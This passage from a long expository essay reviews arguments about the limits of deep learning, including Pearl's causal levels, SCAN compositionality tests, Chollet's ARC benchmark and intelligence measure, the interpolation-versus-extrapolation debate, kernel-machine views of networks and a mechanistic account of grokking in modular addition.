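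"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" illustrates the gap between deep learning and human learning with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score, matched or beat human-level performance on 29 of 49 games. On Frostbite, however, it scored less than 10% as well after 924 hours of play as a professional gamer who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but after two hours of play one of them was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch goals without retraining, for example to get the lowest possible score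 or to beat a friend by only a little.

A reviewer objected that comparing people with the DQN was unfair because people come to the game with years of experience and the DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was another way of putting their point. Unlike Chollet, they did not object to the kind of function a network computes, and they expected future networks to acquire intuitive physics and causal reasoning.

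Marcus, writing at the start of 2018, listed ten limits. Deep learning, he said:

- needs too much data
- transfers poorly to changed tasks
- has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure
- struggles with inferences that go beyond the text
- is opaque
- makes little use of prior knowledge
- does not separate causes from correlations
- assumes a stable world
- gives answers that people cannot fully trust
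- is hard to engineer with

He supported several of these with experiments. A network that played the brick-breaking game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle up or down a little. Across sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage of text, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added a distracting sentence.

Marcus thought most of these problems came from a failure to generalize outside the training data, which he blamed largely on a lack of explicit variables. In f(x) = x, x stands for any number, including those absent from the training data. He wanted engineers to combine networks with symbolic programs that have such variables. He disagreed with Chollet about what networks can represent, writing that with infinite data they could represent any finite deterministic mapping. Some of his examples are now dated. He knew of no attempt to use deep learning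 to answer questions like whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which chatbots now answer easily.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made an argument that does not depend on how networks work. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels:

| Level | Notation | Example |
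|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactuals | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to be true, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability if someone makes x true. The blog post *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) gives the example of an espresso machine with a pressure gauge. The gauge reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but moving the needle by hand does not change the pressure.

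Pearl's claim is that data from one level cannot answer questions at a higher level without further assumptions, however much data there is. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients:

| Blood pressure | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| High | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| All patients | 100 | 58 | 100 | 72 |

Of those who took the drug, 58% recovered, compared with 72% of the others. Suppose that doctors gave the drug mainly to people who already had high blood pressure, and that nothing else affected both the prescription and the recovery. The right comparison is then between patients with the same blood pressure, and Pearl gives the formula for it, with z standing for blood pressure:

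P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Half the patients have normal blood pressure, so the drug would raise the recovery rate from ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60% if nobody took it to ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70% if everyone did.

Suppose instead that doctors gave the drug at random, and that the drug itself raised blood pressure. In that case 58% and 72% are the right figures, and the drug does harm. The table is the same in both cases, and a million more patients in the same proportions would not show which is true. Finding out requires knowing how the data arose or running an experiment. Even an experiment cannot answer the counterfactual question of whether a particular patient who took the drug would have recovered without it, since nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

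Pearl concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". His limit is on the information in the data, so it also applies to a discrete program given only this table, and Chollet's proposal to replace continuous mappings with programs would not remove it. But a system that acts and observes the results, as the DQN did, collects data about interventions. *ML beyond Curve Fitting* similarly calls Pearl's dismissal of most machine learning as curve fitting an overstatement that ignores reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. It still accepts that causal questions need causal assumptions or experiments.

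Researchers disagree about how much causal inference requires special methods. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) repeats the view that standard models can generally handle only observational questions. In *Position* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner argue against Pearl that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for causal inference if applied thoroughly.

### Replies from deep learning researchers

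Marcus's paper drew replies within days. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher, called the paper disappointing and said that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". A translation network, for example, reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and then generates the translation. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning.

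LeCun's reply is weaker against Chollet, who had already said in his companion essay that the source of the labels did not fundamentally matter and that his points also applied to self-supervised and reinforcement learning. Dietterich's reply does not settle how far a network's representations remain useful outside the training data, which was the critics' main concern.

Dietterich and LeCun also described deep learning as a new style of programming. In *Differentiable Programming*, a Facebook post from the same week, LeCun noted that people were building networks with loops and conditionals that changed with the input, much like regular programs, and training them with gradients. This answers the claim that a network has to be a fixed chain of layers. But LeCun added that "true" AI would need other ideas as well. Marcus later wrote in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that by 2018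 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, was saying much the same thing Marcus had said in 2012, that deep learning alone would not be enough.

Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind gave a more detailed reply to Lake and colleagues. They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models, including knowledge of causes, but wanted systems to learn these models for themselves. Scientists can write down a model of physics or pen strokes, but Botvinick and colleagues asked who would write one for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They answered the complaint that their networks needed extensive pretraining by arguing that a hand-built model also depends on its designer's years of experience.

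These researchers disagreed with the critics about whether engineers should build in the abilities that deep learning lacked or let networks learn them. They mostly did not claim that the deep learning of 2017 was close to human-level AI.

### Chollet's remedy, then and in 2025

Chollet wanted models that were more like computer programs. In the companion essay, which he called completely speculative, he imagined systems that use continuous layers for perception and intuition, and loops, branches, lists and sorting operations for exact reasoning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was an early example, but people had written its search procedure by hand. Chollet wanted systems to learn such parts themselves.

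Gradient descent cannot train such a system as a whole, because most programs have no useful gradient to follow. Chollet therefore looked to program synthesis, which searches through possible programs until it finds one that fits the examples. When the search produced similar pieces of code for several tasks, the system would store a general version in a shared library and reuse it. With a large enough library, it could assemble a program for a new task from very little data. Chollet later co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on program synthesis.

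The 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* keeps the rocket and city street examples and still says that most programs cannot be expressed as deep learning models. It drops the example of code from a product description and the list of abilities out of reach "no matter how much data", and its restated conclusion no longer mentions human-annotated data. Chollet writes that models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude since 2017 without making progress on the problems he described, though his examples of language models' mistakes predate the systems of 2026.

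The most important change is that he now distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from systems that search or learn while working on a problem, an approach he calls test-time adaptation. He now applies his old criticism to the fixed networks. He also suggests that useful programs may lie near something like a continuous manifold, so a deep network could learn where to search for them.

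## Tests of recombination and of unfamiliar puzzles, 2017 to 2020

The rocket and the city street were thought experiments, so nobody could score a network on them. From late 2017, researchers addressed the same dispute with tests they could score. The answers followed from simple rules, and the tests gave the network enough information to work out those rules.

### Commands and actions

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". This ability to combine known parts by rule is called systematic compositionality, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack it. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested the networks of its time with a small artificial language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each of which translates into exactly one sequence of actions.

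In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" means that the second half is carried out first. "Walk around left" means turning left and then walking, repeated four times to make a full circle. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice to face the other way, then jumping. The right answer is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

Lake and Baroni used pairs of recurrent networks, the standard design for machine translation at the time. One network reads the command word by word and turns it into a vector, and the other produces actions from that vector one at a time. They tried 180 variants, trained each of them five times for every experiment, and changed which commands they held back for testing:

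| Commands held back | Best variant on this test | Best variant overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| All those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

In the last test, the training data included "jump" thousands of times, but only on its own. It included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". After training, the networks almost never responded correctly to "jump twice" or any other combination with "jump".

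The design in the right-hand column got nearly everything right on the random test and nearly everything wrong on the "jump" test, though both tests used the same language. If it had learned that "x twice" means doing x two times, whatever x is, it would hardly have mattered which commands were missing from training. Neither score is enough to show this alone, since the 99.8% could mean that the networks had learned SCAN's rules, and the 1.2% that the task was too hard for them.

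On the random test, the best overall design reached about 93% after training on 4% of the commands, or roughly 840 of them, so the networks did not simply need more examples. But even in a sample half that size, every short command in the test set had also appeared in training, on its own or as part of a longer command. "Turn left" had a similar advantage. It appeared in training only on its own, but the action LTURN appeared constantly, because "walk left" also requires it. The action JUMP appeared only with the bare command "jump".

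Lake and Baroni also compared the first network's vectors using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. "Run" was close to "look", with a cosine of 0.73. The nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so what the network had learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump".

One could object that nothing in the training data marked "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network did generalize, but it improved gradually with the number of examples, whereas a learner that had the rule would need only one or two.

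Even the successful networks made strange errors. One that had never seen "turn left" as part of a longer command could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni also added the invented sentence "I am daxy" to a small English–French training set 1,000 times. The network then translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

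The follow-up study *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested the network on new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words it already knew well from other combinations. It found considerably more generalization, though it was still not systematic. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) found that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but that their errors followed no pattern that would suggest they had mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that a good score on SCAN is not necessarily evidence of strong generalization.

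### Training a network to recombine

In 2017 Lake and Baroni only suspected that people would find the "jump" test easy. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they gave both people and networks a test in a made-up language, whose nonsense words stood for sequences of colored circles. In one version "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" meant three circles of the color before it, and "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green.

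Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new questions, with the examples still on the screen. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the right sequence was longer than any they had studied. About a quarter of their errors came from treating every word as the name of one color. The figures exclude five people who failed attention checks, and answers from stages in which someone had not learned the examples.

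The network was a small transformer, the design behind large language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. In ordinary training, "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can store the meaning in its weights. Here the network trained on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules, so the words changed meaning from one episode to the next. In each episode, its input was a set of examples and a question. Storing meanings in the weights was useless, so gradient descent could lower the loss only by finding weights that let the network infer the meanings from the examples.

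Lake and Baroni kept the rules of the human test out of the network's training and did not change its weights during the test. In the best of ten training runs, the network answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human rate. The training data included some of the kinds of errors people make, in about the human proportions, so it is less surprising that the network made them too.

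The method also worked on SCAN. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong, and one with the new training got 0.22% wrong. So this kind of function can handle these combinations. The networks failed in 2017 because training had produced the wrong function, as it had with Marcus's network that could copy only even numbers.

However, the new training did not help with SCAN's length test, where the error rate was 100%. The method also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar test in which the model translates English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the questions in it are unlike its examples, but that it cannot yet handle a new kind of episode. They had not tried it on the full complexity of natural language, and they did not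 think that children learn by going through thousands of small grammars.

They also ran preliminary experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, and judged that systematicity was still a challenge for it, or at least an open question. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026. SCAN would also be a poor test of those models, because its rules have been public since 2017 and may be described in the web text used to train them.

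### Measuring how a skill was gained

Lake and Baroni knew which kind of novelty their test contained and designed the training to prepare the network for it. Chollet had addressed the general problem in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he argued that developers who know a task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill at it by building in knowledge or supplying more data.

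A chess program's skill comes from built-in knowledge. To show how skill can also come from data, Chollet imagined a simple table that pairs situations in a video game with the right moves. In a new situation, the program makes the move stored for the most similar situation in the table. With unlimited recorded play, the table could master any video game, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also gave a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

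Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things the same way. This inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Chollet wanted to measure the learning itself, so he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Under this definition, if two learners start with the same knowledge and practice the same amount, the more intelligent one is the one that becomes more skilled at tasks neither could have prepared for.

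His formula states this for a chosen range of tasks:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is one possible course of training that gets the learner to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The main idea is in the fraction, where P is priors, the relevant knowledge the learner starts with, E is the relevant experience it receives, and GD is generalization difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training.

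Chollet defined all three with algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a program S, written H(S), is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and H(S | A) is the length of the shortest one that produces it when A is available for free. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, T the shortest that handles the training examples perfectly, and L the learner before training. Then:

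P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] / H(S)
GD = H(S | T, L) / H(S)

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and L makes 200 of them unnecessary, so P = 0.2. Suppose also that 500 bits are still missing when both T and L are available, so GD = 0.5. A quick learner that takes in 300 bits of relevant information from its examples has E = 0.3 and a fraction of 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slow learner has to see the same examples many times, and E includes the repeated information until the learner has absorbed it, so its E might be 0.8 and its fraction 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero, because its GD would be zero.

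No algorithm can compute H for every program, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests. It implies that a test's tasks must be new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise solve them and write the solutions into the system. It also implies that a test should limit the knowledge and experience it allows, and state openly what they are.

### The first ARC puzzles

The same paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, a test that Chollet designed on these principles. It has 1,000 puzzles, most made by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to build the second and work out its height and width. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 squares, in up to ten colors. Every square has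 to be right, and the solver has three tries.

Chollet published 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation and kept another 200 secret. He meant the puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early:

- objects hold together, persist and affect each other by touching
- some things act towards goals
- small numbers can be counted, compared and added
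- shapes have positions, symmetries, insides and outsides

The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. In one of them, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. It can be reduced to a single row, with R for a red square, B for a blue one and dots for empty squares:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Second example | · B · · R · | · B R · · · |
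| Test | R · · · · B | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "move red three squares to the right". The second example rules this out, because red moves two squares to the left. "Red moves towards blue until it touches it" fits both, and for the test it gives four empty squares, then red, then blue. A person who thinks of the squares as objects finds this rule almost at once, while someone without that idea would face a huge number of rules that fit both examples.

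An ARC puzzle gives a network trained from scratch by gradient descent only about three examples to learn from, and the next puzzle has a different rule. ImageNet provided over a thousand pictures per category. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test. He suggested program synthesis, using a small programming language with core knowledge built in. The solver would search for programs in this language and run the best three on the test grid.

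### The 2020 contest and human scores

A public contest on the website Kaggle used the test in 2020. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper that introduced a later test in the series. The organizers scored the programs on 100 of the secret puzzles. The winning program solved about 20% of them, and no entry based on deep learning solved more than 1%.

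The winning program was a search of roughly the kind Chollet had proposed. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), its author had written 142 operations on grids by hand, such as rotating a grid, splitting it into objects, or picking out the object with the most colored squares. The program tried many chains of these operations and kept those that turned every example's first grid into its second. The runner-up had 50 operations and solved 19%. Combining the two programs raised the score to about 31%, still the record in April 2023.

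The winner wrote, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." Because the test puzzles were secret, contestants could not write the answers into their programs, but they could still study 800 public puzzles and write in useful operations. Much of the winning program's skill therefore came from knowledge its author had built in, as Chollet had warned could happen. That skill was also limited. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) gives three sample puzzles that are simple for people, and the winning program failed two of them.

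In 2019 there was little evidence of how well people did on ARC. Chollet reported only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. A 2021 study cited by Moskvichev and colleagues gave 95 people ten puzzles each from a set of 40, and they solved about 84%. The best estimate came later from *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), which tested 1,729 people across all 800 public puzzles. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. These were not the secret puzzles from the contest, so the comparison with 20% is rough, but the gap is too large for the difference in puzzles to explain it. ARC is often described as "easy for humans", but this is an exaggeration, since an average person fails about a third of the evaluation puzzles.

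A solver might also get a puzzle right for the wrong reason, like the image classifiers that relied on elephant skin. To check for this, Moskvichev and colleagues wrote ten easier puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "copy". People averaged 91% and the winning Kaggle program 51%. The program scored 77% on extending lines to a boundary but only 23% on copying, where people scored 94%. When people got a puzzle wrong, they had often understood the concept but made a mistake in applying it, for example by copying an object correctly and then deleting the original. The program's wrong answers often had no visible connection with the concept.

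### Objections to the measure

An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved and isn't calculated with Chollet's formula. Chollet listed as a weakness that he had not measured how much generalization any puzzle requires. The test instead limits knowledge and experience by design, so its fairness depends on whether the list of core knowledge is right. He acknowledged that psychologists have not settled what knowledge people are born with, and that the puzzles might not capture it well. The comparison with human adults also doesn't account for their decades of experience with pictures, patterns and games.

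The visual format may also favor people. They see colored squares, while the programs in the contest received rows of numbers, in which 2 1 0 1 stands for red, blue, black and blue squares. Moskvichev and colleagues note that people also bring a highly evolved visual system to the task. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) treats the puzzles as more perceptual than quantitative, and therefore as a suitable problem for deep networks. If that is right, some of the early gap came from people's vision rather than their reasoning. Researchers now check for this. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), for instance, gave newer models the ConceptARC puzzles both as text and as images.

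It is also unclear what a high score would prove. Chollet expected that a program with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it with the hope, in the 1970s, that a chess champion program would explain human thought. He had no data on whether ARC scores predict success at anything else. Aguilera Briones likewise worries that the whole ARC series may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The question became pressing once models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a rule it can reuse in closely related ones.

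*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. For many purposes efficiency hardly matters. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays cares how many errors the program makes, not how many X-rays it trained on. Chollet agreed that performance is the right measure when the task is fully specified and is all that anyone wants. His case for efficiency concerns situations the developers did not foresee, for which nobody has collected data.

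Chollet's formula also measures only how efficiently a system uses information. Two systems that learn a puzzle's rule from the same three examples, with the same prior knowledge, get the same score even if one needs a second of computing and the other a week. Chollet mentioned that other versions could include computing, time and energy.

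## The dispute over whether networks only interpolate, from 2020

Chollet attributes local generalization to interpolation, meaning that networks work out the answer for a new input from the training examples around it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that deep networks almost never interpolate. The two claims use different definitions of interpolation.

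### Interpolation inside the convex hull

Balestriero and colleagues used a definition from geometry. Stretch a rubber band around some pins on a board, and the area inside it is the convex hull of the pins. In any number of dimensions, a point x lies in the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

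A network interpolates if the new input lies in this hull, and extrapolates otherwise.

Ruis (2021), in a blog post also called *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, shows why the hull matters less as dimensions are added. In the example, four training points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and new points can fall anywhere in a larger square with sides of length 3. One new point in 9 lands in the hull. With cubes instead of squares, the share is one in 27, and in 100 dimensions it is one in 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

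Balestriero and colleagues state a result for points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of N earlier points goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above that threshold. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³, nearly nine million times the number of training images in the ImageNet contest.

The true number is far larger. The 1988 theorem they cite concerns how many random points one can draw before any of them lands in the hull of the others. With 10¹³ points, a few may lie in the hull of the others, but the next point will still almost certainly fall outside. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a proof that the hull fills most of the ball only at about d^(d/2) points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. In a cube of the same dimension, it takes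 about 2.14^d points, or 10³³. The correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues.

Real pictures do not fill a ball evenly, so they also tested MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They cut each picture down to a few pixels, either by keeping only the center or by shrinking it, and counted how many test pictures fell in the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels, and it was negligible long before they reached full pictures. They then repeated the count on the internal values of an 18-layer ResNet that had trained on ImageNet. The network turns each picture into 512 numbers, of which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random:

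| Test pictures inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

By this definition, an image classifier extrapolates on almost every new picture, including those it classifies correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that with data of high intrinsic dimension, generalizing requires going outside the hull even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

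Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether a sample is inside or outside the hull tells us very little about how well a network will do on it, and that the field needs a better geometric definition. They did not conclude that networks can handle radically new situations.

### Interpolation along a manifold

Chollet defines interpolation differently. In Deep Learning with Python, he describes it as moving along the data manifold, the thin curved surface near which real data lie. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a blur that is not a digit, but one digit can also be morphed gradually into the other through intermediate images that all look like digits. On Chollet's account, a network learns an approximation of this surface and fills in the gaps between training examples that are close together on it.

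The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with a training point every 10 degrees. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighboring training points, lies just outside the hull, because the straight line between them passes 0.004 closer to the center. The center of the circle lies well inside the hull, though no data are near it. Chollet would call the new point interpolation and would not expect a sensible answer at the center.

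(*Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) uses the word in a third sense, for a model that fits every training example exactly, as networks did with random labels.)

Chollet's definition is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly where the manifold of handwritten digits is, let alone that of English sentences. If a network handles a surprising input correctly, one can always say that the input must have been close to the training data on the learned surface. Testing the claim requires a measure of closeness that does not depend on whether the network got the answer right.

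Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to supply one. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 values in the last hidden layer. He then compressed these values with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. With only 8 numbers in the middle layer, and sometimes 4, the reconstructed values gave the same classification accuracy as the originals. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, compared with about half when the middle layer had 16 numbers.

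Bonnasse-Gahot used the 16-number case to test which definition predicted errors better. Whether a test picture was inside the hull was an unreliable guide, but distance predicted errors well in most of his experiments. As Chollet's account predicts, the closer a test picture was to its nearest training picture, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and the effect was stronger in better networks.

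However, compression can make points look surrounded when they are not. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a cube in many dimensions, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and found that eight standard methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all lost this information. The distance result is also partly a product of training, which pulls pictures of the same class together. A picture that is ambiguous to the network will tend to end up between the clusters, where there are few training examples. The experiments also used small networks and test pictures from the same source as the training data, so the result does not show what happens far from that data.

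### Networks as kernel machines

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a broader argument that did not depend on hulls or manifolds. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he argued that a trained network in effect compares the new input with all of its training examples.

A kernel machine does this openly. It stores training examples and computes

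y = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N) + b

The kernel K measures how similar the new input x is to each stored example, and its coefficient a sets how much that example counts. The most similar examples therefore have the most influence on the answer.

Domingos's result comes from looking at what one step of gradient descent does. Training on one example changes the weights, and this also changes the network's output for every other input. For a small step of size ε on example xᵢ, the output for x changes by about

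−ε · L′ᵢ · K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for xᵢ, and ∇y(x) is the list of slopes of the output for x with respect to the weights. Multiplying the lists for x and xᵢ entry by entry and adding up the results gives K. K is large when changes to the same weights strongly affect both outputs in the same direction.

In the exclusive-or network from the start, for example, an engineer trained the two output weights on the inputs 2 and 1, and the output for the inputs 1 and 1 moved from 0 to 0.32. The slopes for the output weights are the values of the hidden units, which are (3, 2) for the training example and (2, 1) for the inputs 1 and 1, so K = 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The slope of the loss was 2 × (−1 − 1) = −4 and the step size was 0.01, so the change is 0.01 × 4 × 8 = 0.32, as before. For the inputs 0 and 0, both hidden values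 are zero, so K is zero and the output does not change.

Adding up these changes over all of training shows that the final output is the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example. Domingos called the accumulated similarity the path kernel, because it depends on the path the weights took. He described kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and thought the result cast doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations.

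The mathematics is sound for very small steps, but there are several objections to reading it as "only memory". One is in Domingos's own paper. In an ordinary kernel machine, the numbers a₁ to a_N and b are fixed after training, but in his formula they depend on the new input x. This difference is important because almost any function fits the formula if the coefficients can vary freely with x. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point.

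Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, worked out a cleaner version, showing that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is the sum of a long series of these machines with different kernels. They also extended the result to training steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) later removed this error for classifiers by changing the kernel.

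A second objection is that what counts as "similar" depends on training, because the path kernel compares inputs by how the network learns to treat them. Domingos himself noted that two inputs can be far apart and still count as similar, like the peaks of a sine wave.

A model can be a kernel machine and still work far from its training data. Suppose a model has a single weight, y = wx, starting at w = 0, and is trained on one example, an input of 3 with an output of 6. Gradient descent moves w to 2, and the model then doubles every number correctly, including a million. Domingos's theorem applies to this model in full, and its kernel is the product of the two inputs. The theorem therefore does not show whether a network has learned a rule or a list of cases, which has to be tested by experiment. In experiments by Courtois and colleagues, networks solved simple tasks perfectly. On the harder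 task of recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on shapes that differed too much from those in the training data.

### An exact method in a small network

Chollet's favorite example of a rule that networks fail to learn is addition. In the 2025 edition of Deep Learning with Python, he writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums can reach very high accuracy but will still make occasional mistakes. He puts the accuracy of language models that cannot run code at about 70%. He argues that a chain of continuous transformations is poorly suited to step-by-step logic such as carrying a digit, so the network guesses by interpolating.

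Researchers have examined the inside of a network and found an exact method for at least one kind of addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

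The network soon answered all of its training sums correctly and nearly all the unseen sums wrongly. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%, though an engineer would normally have stopped earlier and concluded that the network had memorized its data. Other researchers had first described this delayed generalization, known as grokking, in 2022.

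Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network was doing. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

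cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A full turn around the circle returns the angle to where it started, so the method handles 100 + 50 without a separate step to subtract 113.

One circle would leave little room for error, since the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998. The network uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, different wrong answers come close to the right one. The network adds the five scores, which reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

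The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also replaced the network's scores with a formula of five cosine terms, which cut the loss on unseen sums by about four-fifths.

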